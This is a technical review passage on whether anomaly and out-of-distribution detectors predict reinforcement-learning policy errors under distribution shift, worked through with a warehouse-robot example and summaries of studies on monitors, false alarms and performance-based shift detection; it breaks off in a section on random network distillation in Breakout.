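# Anomaly Detection as a Predictor of Reinforcement Learning Policy Failures under Distribution Shift

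## What unusual states and policy errors are, and how their overlap is measured

Reinforcement learning trains software to make decisions by trial and error. The software acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the software observes to an action. Engineers often train a robot's policy in a simulator, where crashes don't damage hardware, and then install it on a real machine. The simulator never matches the real world exactly. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for the difference between the situations in training and those in deployment. A policy that did well in training can do badly under distribution shift.

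An anomaly detector (also outlier detector, or out-of-distribution detector) is a program that scores how unlike a set of normal examples a new example is. Attached to a policy, it can raise an alarm when the robot gets into an unfamiliar situation. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) describes the hope that the robot can then defer to someone else or switch to a safe controller. Engineers can also collect the flagged situations and search them for policy errors. These uses assume that the unusual situations are the ones in which the policy errs. That assumption needs checking, because a detector measures only how unusual a situation is, not whether the policy errs in it.

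### A robot leaves the simulator

A wheeled robot, trained in a simulated warehouse, carries bins from shelves to a packing station in a real one. The state is the full situation at one moment, including the positions and speeds of the robot, shelves, people and forklifts. The observation is the part of the state that reaches the robot, such as a camera image, distance readings and wheel speed. The policy uses the observation to choose the robot's next action, such as steering left or braking. The anomaly detector usually receives no more information than the policy, so "unusual state" in this field nearly always means a state that produces unusual observations.

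The robot receives a reward after every action, say +1 for delivering a bin, −1 for a collision and 0 for anything else. The return is the sum of rewards from now until the end of the episode, which here is one delivery run. Because the return depends on luck as well as skill (a person may or may not step out from behind a shelf), we use the expected return, the average over many runs from the same point. The action value or Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the expected return if the robot takes action a in state s and then acts optimally. With a forklift crossing ahead, Q(s, brake) might be 0.9 and Q(s, speed up) might be −0.4.

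*Towards Instance-Optimality in Online PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines two versions of the Q-value. One is the expected return if the robot takes action a and then acts optimally. The other is the expected return if it takes action a and then follows its own policy, which may be mediocre. The two values can differ, since turning into a narrow aisle may be fine for a perfect driver but a bad idea for this robot. Q here means the first version unless the text says otherwise.

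### From a score to an alarm

To fit a detector, engineers run the finished policy under normal conditions and record what happens. They fit the detector to these recordings, called the nominal data, without using any examples of faults. Mittag and colleagues, for instance, recorded thirty runs of a policy that lands a simulated spacecraft and fitted eight detectors to them.

The detector summarises the recordings and then measures how far a new observation lies from the summary. A classical summary consists of the average μ of the recorded readings and their covariance matrix Σ, which holds how much each reading varies and which readings vary together. The score of a new observation x is then its squared Mahalanobis distance:

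z = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

For a single reading, the formula reduces to the square of the number of standard deviations from the mean. If the wheel speed in the nominal data averages 1.0 metres per second with a standard deviation of 0.1, a speed of 1.3 lies three standard deviations out and scores 3² = 9. Other detectors train a neural network to compress and reconstruct normal observations, and use the reconstruction error as the score. Still others learn to predict the next state from the current state and action, and use the prediction error as the score.

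A detector needs a threshold to turn scores into alarms. A common choice is the 95th percentile of the nominal scores, the value that 95% of them stay below. If the wheel-speed readings follow a bell curve, this threshold is about 3.8, so a reading of 1.3 metres per second raises an alarm and 1.1 does not. The detector then flags about 5% of normal states, which means about 25 false alarms in a run of 500 normal steps.

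Robotics researchers therefore often set the threshold using whole runs. They record the highest score in each normal run and choose the threshold from these maxima. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses their 0.9 quantile. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026), whose policies were trained by imitating demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning, uses 19 successful runs per task and allows a false alarm rate of 5%, which puts the threshold at the highest of the 19 maxima. If a new successful run comes from the same source as the other 19, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest maximum, so the new run has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the threshold. This way of setting thresholds is called conformal prediction.

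The guarantee holds only if the calibration runs and the test run are independent draws from the same distribution, a condition that *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) states formally. Distribution shift violates this condition. For example, new lighting in the warehouse could push every run over the threshold, including successful ones, which would raise the false alarm rate from the guaranteed 5% to 100%.

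### Policy errors and failed tasks

Q-values give a way to say when a policy errs. The value gap of an action is the Q-value of the best available action minus the Q-value of the action in question:

gap(s, a) = max over b of Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)

Braking for the forklift has a gap of zero, and speeding up has a gap of 0.9 − (−0.4) = 1.3. A policy error is an action whose gap exceeds a tolerance, say 0.1.

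A tolerance keeps nearly optimal actions from being counted as errors. *Low-Complexity Policy Tessellations in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses no tolerance and defines policy error as the share of states in which the learned action differs from the exact optimum. This is workable on small problems, where a computer can calculate the optimum for every state of a grid. In the warehouse, this standard would make it an error to pass a pillar on the left if that action has a value of 0.90 and passing on the right has a value of 0.91. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) points out that confusing two such actions does little harm, because the chosen action is still nearly optimal.

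A tolerance can miss small losses that add up. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) criticizes the gap between the best and second-best action because it measures the loss from departing from the best action just once, and the value gap used here has the same limitation. With a tolerance of 0.1, a policy that loses 0.05 at each of twenty steps makes no errors, yet its losses total 1, the value of a whole delivery.

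Nobody knows the true Q-values of a real warehouse, which is the bigger difficulty. In some simulated worlds, a model checker, a program that exhaustively works through the possible courses of events, can compute them. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) uses one to rank the available actions in each state. Software testers call such a source of correct answers an oracle. Where there is no model checker, a human expert or a stronger agent can serve as the oracle, and sometimes bugs can be found without Q-values. *Gimitest* (2026), a testing tool, does this with a rule from earlier work: if a policy solves a test case but fails an easier version of it, the policy has a bug. When the task is to balance a pole on a cart, the easier version starts with the pole closer to upright. The method found over 100 such bugs.

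Most experiments use a coarser measure, task failure, which here means that the episode ends before the bin arrives. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses an oracle that takes in a whole trajectory and returns pass or fail. Task failure is easy to record and is what the warehouse owner cares about. But a robot can make an error and still succeed, for example by braking too late and scraping past the forklift before delivering the bin. It can also do everything right and fail because a shelf collapses in front of it.

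Failures that involve no policy error are not rare in testing. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) examined a self-driving car planner's failures in 15,000 simulated tests and checked whether a modification could have avoided each one. With a diverse set of simulated behaviours, it found no such modification for 15 of 153 failures in a right-turn scene and 80 of 235 in a crossing scene. About a third of the crossing failures therefore involved no mistake that the method could find. A detector that raised no alarm in those runs would be penalised for missing a failure, even though it had missed no policy error.

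Scoring whole runs also leaves open when the alarm must sound. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which studies generative policies that robots learn from demonstrations, counts a detection if the alarm sounds at any point in a failed run. The surgical-robot study requires the alarm to sound when the failure begins or later. Under the looser rule, an alarm triggered by a harmless reflection two seconds into a run counts as detecting a crash at 40 seconds.

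### Counting the overlap

Each state is either flagged or not, and in each the policy either errs or does not. The warehouse offers an example of every combination:

- Flagged and erring: a contractor has installed a glass door, the distance readings resemble nothing in the nominal data, and the robot drives at the door at full speed.
- Flagged and correct: someone has repainted the floor green, the detector fires, and the robot steers exactly as it should.
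- Unflagged and erring: a forklift approaches a junction, as forklifts often did in the simulator, where they always gave way. This one does not. Every reading is ordinary and the robot speeds up.
- Unflagged and correct: the aisle is empty and the robot drives straight on.

The green floor is unusual, so the detector worked as designed, but its alarm is false as a prediction of policy error. Irrelevant changes like this are a major source of false alarms. The forklift belongs to a class of errors that no measure of unfamiliarity in the observations can be expected to catch. An anomaly alone also doesn't show whether the policy will fail. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), a robot trained by imitation on only white and grey towels usually failed when given a towel outside that range, but it could also succeed.

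Four numbers describe how well alarms and errors match. The base error rate is the share of all states in which the policy errs. Recall is the share of the errors that the detector flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of error-free states that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged states in which the policy errs, and it follows from the other three:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

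Suppose the robot passes through 1,000 states and errs in 50 of them, a base error rate of 5%. If the detector has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, it flags 45 of the 50 errors and about 48 of the 950 error-free states.

| | Policy errs | Policy acts acceptably | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | about 48 | about 93 |
| Not flagged | 5 | about 902 | about 907 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

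Precision is 45 out of 93, or about 48%, so slightly more than half of the alarms are false. The detector still does far better than picking states at random, which would find an error one time in twenty.

If errors are ten times rarer and the detector is unchanged, it takes 10,000 states to collect 50 errors. The detector still flags 45 of them, but it also flags 5% of the 9,950 error-free states, or about 498, so precision drops to roughly 8%. Restoring the earlier precision would require lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to just under 0.5%.

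For this reason, precision measured on a test set may not hold in deployment. The surgical-robot evaluation contained 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones, which is sensible for studying how a detector responds to many kinds of failure. A detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate would reach almost 99% precision on those runs. The same detector would reach about 15% in a hospital where one run in a hundred fails.

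Many papers avoid the problem by reporting AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not change with the base rate, so it is useful for comparing detectors but a poor guide to what an operator will experience. It also depends on what the researchers count as positive. In *OOD-RL-Bench* the positives are the moments after an injected fault, regardless of what the policy does, so a high AUROC there means that the detector picks up faults, but not necessarily policy errors.

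### Out of distribution and out of model scope

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) draws this distinction between two tasks for a monitor of an image classifier, a network that assigns a label to a picture. Out-of-distribution detection finds inputs that do not come from the training distribution, while out-of-model-scope detection finds inputs that the particular model gets wrong. If Ω(x) is the correct label for an input x and f(x) is the model's label, the model's scope is the set of inputs for which f(x) = Ω(x). Training a different network on the same data changes the scope but not the training distribution. For a policy, the corresponding set is the set of states where the value gap of the chosen action is within the tolerance.

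Guérin and colleagues argue that out-of-distribution detection is only a stand-in for detecting errors, and an ill-defined one. They brightened the pictures in CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, in steps, and the network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. There is no good way to say at which step the pictures leave the distribution, but anyone with the correct labels can say which pictures the network got wrong.

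Their main experiment measured how many errors a perfect out-of-distribution detector would catch. No such detector exists, but the researchers knew the source of each picture, so they could simulate one that rejects every foreign picture and accepts every familiar one. They used three image datasets as the familiar pictures and paired each with nine foreign sets: three with objects of unknown classes, three with altered pictures (brightened, blurred or pixelated), and three with adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes computed to fool the network. Testing each pairing with two network designs gave 54 scenarios.

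The perfect detector had a precision of 1 on unknown classes by definition, because a network trained to recognize only cats and dogs will always misclassify a frog. Its median recall on these classes was still below 0.93, so in most cases it missed more than 7% of the network's errors. Both recall and precision were lower on altered pictures and adversarial attacks. Precision fell because the network had classified many of the rejected pictures correctly.

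The 7% figure depends on how many ordinary pictures the test contains, because a perfect out-of-distribution detector misses exactly the errors that the network makes on ordinary pictures. With equal numbers of ordinary and unknown pictures, and a network that is 93% accurate on the ordinary ones, the detector's recall is about 0.93. If only one picture in ten is unknown, recall falls to about 0.61 with the same network and detector. Recall would therefore be lower in deployments where most inputs are ordinary than it was in the experiment.

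Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors across the 54 scenarios, and the ranking depended on the goal. A method called Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the network's internal features for the training data and rejects whatever falls outside them, clearly caught the most errors, but it did not stand out as an out-of-distribution detector. The goal also affects how the monitor should be fitted. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its own 50,000 training pictures, and it makes little sense to give those to the monitor as examples of safe input. When the researchers left out misclassified training pictures, the recall of a simple version of Outside-the-Box rose from 0.75 to 0.77 while precision stayed at about 0.68. The gain is small, but it was consistent across scenarios and takes no extra effort.

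In a follow-up, *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) note that a high AUROC means a good threshold exists but does not guarantee that it can be found in advance. They tuned thresholds for 24 monitors against nine kinds of shift. The best thresholds came from tuning on ordinary images together with samples of the shift the monitor would later face, which are seldom available in practice. Adding samples of other, unrelated shifts did not make up for their absence. The usual rule of accepting 95% of correct predictions also did worse than a tuned threshold on measures that balance missed errors against false alarms.

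Two differences between policies and classifiers complicate the transfer. A picture usually has one right label, while several actions may be acceptable in the same state. A policy also helps to produce its own future inputs, as Mittag and colleagues stress. If the warehouse robot makes an unflagged error at a junction, it may end up wedged against a shelf a moment later. Any detector would correctly flag that state, but too late to warn of the error that led to it.

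Researchers working to certify neural networks for aircraft have since adopted the distinction, though their terminology is a little muddled. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) call an input out-of-model-scope when the network's internal representation lacks the features needed for its task. Their monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96 at telling image crops that contain a runway from crops that do not. This score does not measure how well the monitor separates correct predictions from wrong ones.

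*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) keeps Guérin's meaning and tests both kinds of monitor on a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. The out-of-distribution monitor uses only the picture, and flags it if its brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges is extreme compared with the training data. The model-scope monitor checks the network's internal features and flags those unlike the ones that accompanied correct detections in training. The network erred on 20.2% of the 2,212 test pictures.

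Dario and colleagues report the share of all pictures that each monitor correctly and wrongly rejected, which gives its precision and recall. The out-of-distribution monitor correctly rejected 4.1% and wrongly rejected 15.0%. Its precision was about 21%, barely above the 20.2% expected from random flagging, and it caught about a fifth of the errors by flagging about a fifth of the pictures. On this test set, unusual brightness or texture carried almost no information about whether the model was wrong. The model-scope monitor caught about as many errors with less than half the false alarms, for a precision of about 38%.

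The researchers then degraded the pictures artificially in five ways, at three strengths each. The out-of-distribution monitor flagged only about a fifth of the pictures under mild frosted blur and about 40% in light fog, but nearly all of them under noise of any strength and under the strongest brightening. In the heaviest fog it flagged about 95% of the pictures and so caught almost all of the errors, but its precision was no better than the base error rate of 29%. Under medium noise, the network erred on 60% of the pictures but on only about 20% of those that the model-scope monitor flagged, so a flagged picture was less likely to contain an error than an unflagged one. A plausible reason is that this monitor examines the features of each runway the network detects, so when noise hides the runway altogether and the network detects none, the monitor has nothing to examine and raises no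 alarm.

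## Why changes the policy ignores cause false alarms

An anomaly detector scores its whole input, but a policy may respond to only part of that input. When only the rest changes, the detector raises alarms while the policy keeps acting correctly, as the warehouse robot does on the repainted floor. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that false positives cause needless shutdowns and lead operators to ignore alerts.

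### One term for every feature

The squared Mahalanobis distance, z = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ), makes the mechanism easy to see. Suppose the observation consists of d features that vary independently in the nominal data. Independence makes every entry of the covariance matrix Σ off the diagonal zero, and the diagonal holds the variances σ₁² to σ_d². The inverse matrix then has 1/σ₁² to 1/σ_d² on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and multiplying out gives

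z = ((x₁ − μ₁)/σ₁)² + ((x₂ − μ₂)/σ₂)² + … + ((x_d − μ_d)/σ_d)²

Each term is the squared number of standard deviations between one feature and its average. If we standardise the features, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the score is the sum of their squares. This sum doesn't depend on the policy, so a feature that the policy ignores counts as much as one that determines whether the robot brakes.

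The warehouse robot in this example has ten such features. The policy uses six of them, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle and the robot's own speed. It ignores the other four: floor brightness, floor hue, lamp colour and air temperature. If all ten follow bell curves, each squared term averages 1 under normal conditions, so the score averages 10 and has a chi-squared distribution with ten degrees of freedom. The 95th percentile of that distribution is 18.3, so a detector with its threshold there flags 5% of normal states.

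Suppose the owner moves the robot to another building, where the average of each of the four ignored features shifts by two standard deviations. Nothing else changes. The term for each shifted feature now averages 1 + 2² = 5 instead of 1, so the score averages 6 × 1 + 4 × 5 = 26, well above the threshold. The detector flags about 79% of the states in which the policy acts correctly.

In the earlier example of 1,000 states, the detector caught 45 of the 50 errors with a precision of 48%. After the move, it raises about 750 false alarms instead of 48. If it still catches 45 errors, its precision falls to 45 out of 795, or just under 6%. The shift also raises the scores of states where the policy errs, so recall would probably rise, but even catching all 50 errors would give a precision of only about 6%. Picking states at random would give 5%, so the alarms are now almost useless for finding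 errors, even though the policy is as good as it was before.

Engineers can fix this detector by refitting it to recordings from the new building. But they first need to know that the robot behaved well in those recordings, and the detector was meant to warn them of failures before they knew how the robot behaved there.

Small changes are enough to cause false alarms when there are many features. Suppose an image has 10,000 independent pixels and new lighting shifts each one by a fifth of a standard deviation. No single pixel looks unusual, but together the shifts push about 87% of the images over the 95th percentile.

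Correlations between real pixels can make false alarms more or less likely. If two standardised features with a correlation of 0.9 both rise by two standard deviations, they add only about 4.2 to the score, because they often rise together in the training data. If only one rises by that amount, they add about 21. A harmless change can therefore score high enough to cause a false alarm because it alters only one of two features that usually vary together, as when someone lays a darker floor but the lamps stay equally bright.

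*SEVI* (2026), which studies safe reinforcement learning on real robots, reports a large jump of this kind. After one robot learned to insert a USB plug, the researchers tested it with unfamiliar objects nearby, a rearranged cable and a different appearance around the socket. The distance between the new observations and the training data, measured on features inside a network, averaged about 1.2 in normal runs and exceeded 8.5 in runs with the new objects and cable arrangements. The goal of the task and the definition of safety stayed the same. Some alarms could still be correct, because a rearranged cable may require a different movement, but the distance alone cannot show whether the cable or the unfamiliar objects caused the increase.

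### Ignored features that do not change

Ignored features also cause problems even when their distribution doesn't shift. Their small moment-to-moment variations add noise to the anomaly score. Engineers have to set the threshold high enough to tolerate this noise, which makes a change in an important feature harder to detect.

Suppose one important feature moves by three standard deviations and everything else behaves normally. How often the detector notices depends on how many features go into the score:

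| Features in the score | Threshold for 5% false alarms | Share of changed states flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Only the one that moved | 3.8 | 85% |
| The six the policy uses | 12.6 | 59% |
| All ten | 18.3 | 49% |

The false-alarm rate is 5% in every row, so this effect lowers recall without adding false alarms. If the policy erred in exactly the changed states, and these made up 5% of all states, precision would fall from 47% in the top row to 34% in the bottom row.

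Refitting the detector in the new building corrects for the shift but doesn't remove the noise. Removing the four ignored features fixes both problems, so the move no longer affects the score and recall rises from 49% to 59%. But removing a feature is safe only if neither the policy nor the task depends on it.

### Ignored by the policy, irrelevant to the task

A feature is policy-irrelevant if changing it doesn't change the policy's action, and task-irrelevant if changing it doesn't change which actions are acceptable. People often confuse the two, but a feature can have either property without the other.

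| | Task-irrelevant | Task-relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-irrelevant | Someone paints the floor green. The robot acts as before, and its action is still acceptable. | The floor is wet and shines. The robot ignores the shine and brakes at its usual distance, which is now too short. |
| Policy-relevant | In the simulator, yellow lines marked every junction, and the robot learned to slow down at the lines. The real lines have worn away, so it enters the junction at full speed. | A shelf stands in a new place. The robot has to change course and does so, well or badly. |

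Only the green floor is certain to be harmless. It changes neither the policy's action nor the set of acceptable actions, so any action that was correct before is still correct. Existing errors also remain, which is why the flagged states still include some. In the other cells, the change may or may not cause an error. The wet floor doesn't matter if the robot is already moving slowly, and a robot that misses the yellow lines may slow down anyway because it sees a forklift.

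As the wet floor example shows, a detector should not disregard every change that the policy ignores, because the policy may ignore something it needs. Its action then stays the same when it should change, and a monitor that checks only for changes in the action would miss the problem. An agent that ignores the coin it is supposed to collect has the same defect.

The physical cause of a change also isn't enough to tell whether it matters to the policy. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a survey, repeats a distinction between sensory shifts, such as nightfall, which change the observation but not how the environment behaves, and semantic shifts, such as a change in tyre friction, which change how it behaves. A sensory shift can still be dangerous, because darkness can hide a pedestrian. Some semantic shifts are harmless, since a car driving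 slowly along a straight road should do the same thing on slightly worse tyres.

Image classifiers can rely on features that are irrelevant to their task, such as the background of a picture. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, distinguish invariant features, such as the shape of a bird's beak, from environmental ones, such as the water behind it. They trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds on pictures in which most waterbirds appeared over water. When they then showed the networks scenery without any of these birds, the networks labelled, on average, 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds.

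The familiar background also caused detection errors. Ming and colleagues set each threshold to accept 95% of the ordinary bird pictures. At that threshold, a Mahalanobis detector using the network's internal features accepted 69% of the birdless land and water scenes, but under 1% of pictures whose background was also unfamiliar. Environmental features can therefore cause false alarms when they change and contribute to misses when they stay familiar.

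### Testing whether a feature matters

In a simulator, engineers can test a feature's relevance directly by changing it in one state, holding the other features fixed, and running the policy from both versions. If the action changes, the policy uses the feature in that state. If the action stays the same but the return falls sharply, the policy may be ignoring a feature it needs. Engineers should compare the return with what another policy could achieve from the same state, because some changes make the task harder for any policy, such as moving the packing station to the far end of the warehouse.

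In *ReCCoVER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) turned this idea into a procedure for finding causal confusion, which is reliance on a correlation that held in training but may not hold elsewhere. They begin with critical states, which the agent values more highly than any state it can reach in one step and which typically come just before a large reward. In each critical state, the program sets one feature at a time to a new value and keeps only the changes that lead to rare states. In the experiments, a state counted as rare if it had occurred at most once in the recorded runs.

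The program then runs the policy for a few steps in each altered state and records its return. It does the same with alternative policies, each trained without access to certain features. If every policy fails, the altered task may be impossible. If the original policy fails and an alternative does well, the original probably depended on a misleading correlation.

In one test, a taxi on a five-by-five grid has to fetch a passenger and take them to a destination. Gajcin and Dusparic added a description of the passenger that usually matched the destination, and deliberately trained a faulty policy by scrambling the destination. This policy learned to infer the destination from the description, which worked as long as the two agreed.

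The program found 16 critical states and created about nine altered versions of each. It detected confusion in four of the 16, all where the taxi was about to drop off its passenger. Changing the destination made the faulty policy fail in those states, while an alternative policy that ignored the description did well. The program found nothing wrong in the states where the taxi was about to pick someone up, which is correct because the destination doesn't matter yet.

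The taxi example also shows why one has to compare both actions and returns. The faulty policy ignores the destination, so changing the destination does not change the action. Someone who compared only actions would conclude that the change was harmless, even though the taxi is about to leave its passenger in the wrong place. Changing the passenger's description does change the action, although it should not.

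In a second test, a car had learned to copy the vehicle ahead and ignore the traffic light. The program found two critical states and detected confusion in one of them, where the light was red and the vehicle ahead drove through it. Making the car ignore the vehicle ahead for the whole trip would be the wrong repair, because the car still needs to avoid hitting it. A feature's relevance can therefore depend on the state, so an engineer who removes a feature from the detector because it was irrelevant in one state may lose a useful warning in another.

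Gajcin and Dusparic call their work exploratory. They built the faults into the policies themselves, so the tests show that the method can find a known fault but don't measure how often such faults occur. They considered only four sets of features in the taxi task and three in the traffic task, and worked out by hand which parts of the state space were affected. The method also needs a state made of separate, adjustable features. A warehouse camera supplies pixels instead, and there is no simple way to change the "wetness" in a real photograph.

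### Does every change in the dynamics make a policy worse?

One theoretical argument implies that some of these distinctions are unnecessary. In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) claim that a policy trained under one set of dynamics (the rules by which the state responds to actions) is suboptimal whenever the dynamics move outside the range covered in training. If they are right, an alarm that correctly detects such a change is never false, at least in the sense that the policy is no longer optimal.

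One method trains several critics, networks that estimate Q-values. Training encourages the critics to agree on data from the ordinary simulator and to disagree on data from simulators with altered friction, mass or noise. Engineers then feed the critics recordings from the place where they want to use the policy. If the critics disagree strongly, the engineers don't deploy it.

The theoretical argument has two steps. First, any change in the dynamics parameters φ changes the policy's action values by at least a certain amount. Second, because the action values differ, the policy must rank the actions wrongly somewhere.

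The first step makes two smoothness assumptions. The reward changes by at most L_R times the change in state and action, and the distribution of next states shifts by at most L_T times the change in φ. These assumptions set upper bounds on change but no lower bounds, which matters because the conclusion is a lower bound.

The gap appears in the proof. Let G be the largest difference between the policy's action values under the old and the new dynamics. Let D be the largest difference that the new dynamics make to a single update of those values. The triangle inequality gives

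(1 + γ) G ≥ D

where γ, the discount factor, sets how much later rewards count. This is correct. A separate lemma then shows that D ≤ U, where U is proportional to the change in φ. Danesh and colleagues conclude that (1 + γ) G ≥ U, but this does not follow. If Anna is at least as tall as Ben, and Ben is at most two metres tall, Anna need not be two metres tall.

A ceiling fan speeding up in the warehouse is a counterexample. The state evolves differently, so the dynamics have changed. But a robot that ignores the fan collects the same rewards, so its action values don't change and G is zero. The paper's list of parameters that engineers might randomise includes lighting, texture and colour, which often affect the robot's movement no more than the fan does.

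The second step fails even when the values do change. Suppose the robot makes a single choice between delivering a large bin, which earns 10, and a small one, which earns 5. Both deliveries always succeed, so the action values are 10 and 5. Then the floor becomes slippery and each delivery succeeds only 80% of the time, which lowers the values to 8 and 4. The large bin is still the right choice, so a policy that chooses it remains optimal and, under the definition used here, makes no error.

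More generally, if no action value changes by more than ε, an action that led all others by more than 2ε still leads. Here the largest change is 2 and the lead was 5, so the same action must still lead. Danesh and colleagues prove that the action values can move by at most an amount proportional to the change in φ. This supports nearly the opposite of their claim, because it means a small enough change in φ does not alter any decision in which one action clearly leads.

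A change can reverse the order of the values. On a very slippery floor, the large bin might fall off so often that its value drops to 4 while the small bin's value stays at 5. Whether this happens depends on the particular change, so detecting that something has changed is not enough to predict it.

The experiments are more useful than the proof. Danesh and colleagues changed the mass of a simulated four-legged robot and trained its policy further in three rounds, each on a wider range of masses. As the range approached the target environment, the critics disagreed less on the target data and the policy earned higher returns there. This is evidence that disagreement can track performance. But both quantities improved with further training, so their correlation across the rounds doesn't show that disagreement can distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones for a finished policy.

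### Raising an alarm only when performance drops

The most direct way to avoid alarms about harmless changes is to monitor how well the policy performs instead of what it observes. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) presents a detector that does this. It raises an alarm when a robot performs worse than a guarantee computed during training allows.

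The guarantee comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds how well a trained system will do on new cases from the same source. Each run has a cost between 0 and 1; in a grasping task, 0 means success and 1 means failure. If a policy has an average cost of C_S on m training environments, then with probability at least 1 − δ its expected cost on new environments from the same distribution is at most

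C_S + √R, where R = (D₂ + ln(2√m / (δ/2)³)) / (2m)

D₂ measures how far training moved the distribution over policies from its starting point. The guarantee tightens with more training environments and loosens as D₂ grows. Farid and colleagues trained their policies by minimising such a bound rather than using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

After deployment, the robot makes n runs with an average cost of C_test. Let τ be the amount by which C_test exceeds the bound, or zero if it does not. If the new environments were no harder for the policy than the old ones, the probability of a result at least this bad, the p-value, would be at most

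p ≤ exp(−2nτ²)

The detector raises an alarm when this figure drops to 5% or below. A second version computes a confidence interval for the increase in cost and lets the user set limits on false alarms and missed shifts. Both versions return "unknown" when there is too little evidence to decide either way.

In the first experiment, a robot arm learned in simulation to pick up mugs using an overhead depth image, with 500 mugs in the training set. The paper gives the bound as 0.1, which must be rounded, because √R is at least 0.14 with 500 mugs and δ = 0.01. With a bound of 0.14, two failures in a row give a p-value limit of 5.2%, slightly too high to raise an alarm, and three in a row give 1.2%.

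The researchers then replaced the mugs with bowls. The detector had raised no alarm for mugs, but it raised one after four bowls in simulation and after three on a real arm. When the researchers instead spread the mugs over a wider area, the real arm failed more often and the detector raised an alarm at a range of 0.5 metres.

The second experiment compared the detector with two common alternatives. A drone learned to use a depth image to choose among prerecorded manoeuvres, and was penalised for passing within half a metre of an obstacle. Both alternatives use the policy's output. Maximum softmax probability is the probability of the policy's preferred manoeuvre, and MaxLogit is the raw score from which that probability is computed. In both methods, a low value counts as a sign of an unfamiliar situation.

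For the decisive test, Farid and colleagues placed exactly four obstacles at random positions. The drone's expected cost was nearly the same as in training, in fact 0.02 lower. They drew sets of ten such environments and counted how many sets each detector flagged:

| Detector | Sets flagged |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 100% |
| MaxLogit | 98.6% |
| Performance bound | 0.1% |

The two alternatives also flagged environments that were easier than the training ones, and their false alarm rate exceeded the intended 5% even on new environments from the training distribution.

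This difference is large, but it is not quite the effect that the Mahalanobis sum produces. A detector that reads only the policy's output cannot react to a feature that does not affect that output. The drone's policy did respond to the four obstacles, because their positions determined which manoeuvres were acceptable, and its confidence changed. Farid and colleagues call this shift task-irrelevant in the sense that it did not raise the average cost. Their result shows that a shift can change a policy's inputs and confidence without worsening its average performance.

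However, the alternatives flagged more of the harder environments than the performance bound did when the policy performed only slightly worse in them. The bound reacts slowly because it requires strong statistical evidence. In a test with a real drone and smaller gaps between the obstacles, ten runs gave only 81% confidence, short of the 95% needed for an alarm.

A test with a fan showed the advantage of the performance bound. Wind does not appear in the depth image, so a detector that uses only the policy's output could not have detected it directly. The performance bound raised an alarm when the fan ran at full strength, about 5 metres per second, because the drone was passing too close to the obstacles.

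This approach detects a problem only after the robot has performed badly. Suppose the mug-picking arm moves to a place where its true failure rate is 30%. With a bound of 0.14, ten attempts trigger an alarm only if at least six fail, which happens about 5% of the time. With a hundred attempts, the alarm requires at least 27 failures and would go off about 78% of the time, but by then the arm has dropped about thirty mugs. That is tolerable for mugs, but not for a warehouse robot whose failures are collisions with people.

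Checking the score after every run weakens the guarantee, because the 5% limit applies to a batch whose size was fixed in advance and each repeated test adds another chance of a false alarm. Farid and colleagues leave to future work a version for continuous use and one that would use predicted costs, so that the robot need not fail first. Their alarm also applies to a whole batch of runs, so an engineer cannot use it to identify the state in which the policy erred.

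### A Breakout agent on a grey background

A detector that ignores performance can react much sooner, but someone then has to check whether its alarms correspond to worse performance. In *A Decision Metric for the Use of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Selby and Staley (2022) trained an agent to play Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. After the agent had trained for 20 million steps on a black background, they made the background lighter.

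Selby and Staley's detector uses random network distillation. One network has fixed random weights, and a second is trained to reproduce its output on the states the agent encounters in training. The second network's error should be larger in states unlike those, so this error measures unfamiliarity. The standard version detected only drastic background changes. Selby and Staley passed the first network's output through a sine function, sin(βx). A larger β makes the output vary more rapidly from state to state. This makes the output harder to predict in unfamiliar states, so the detector is more sensitive.

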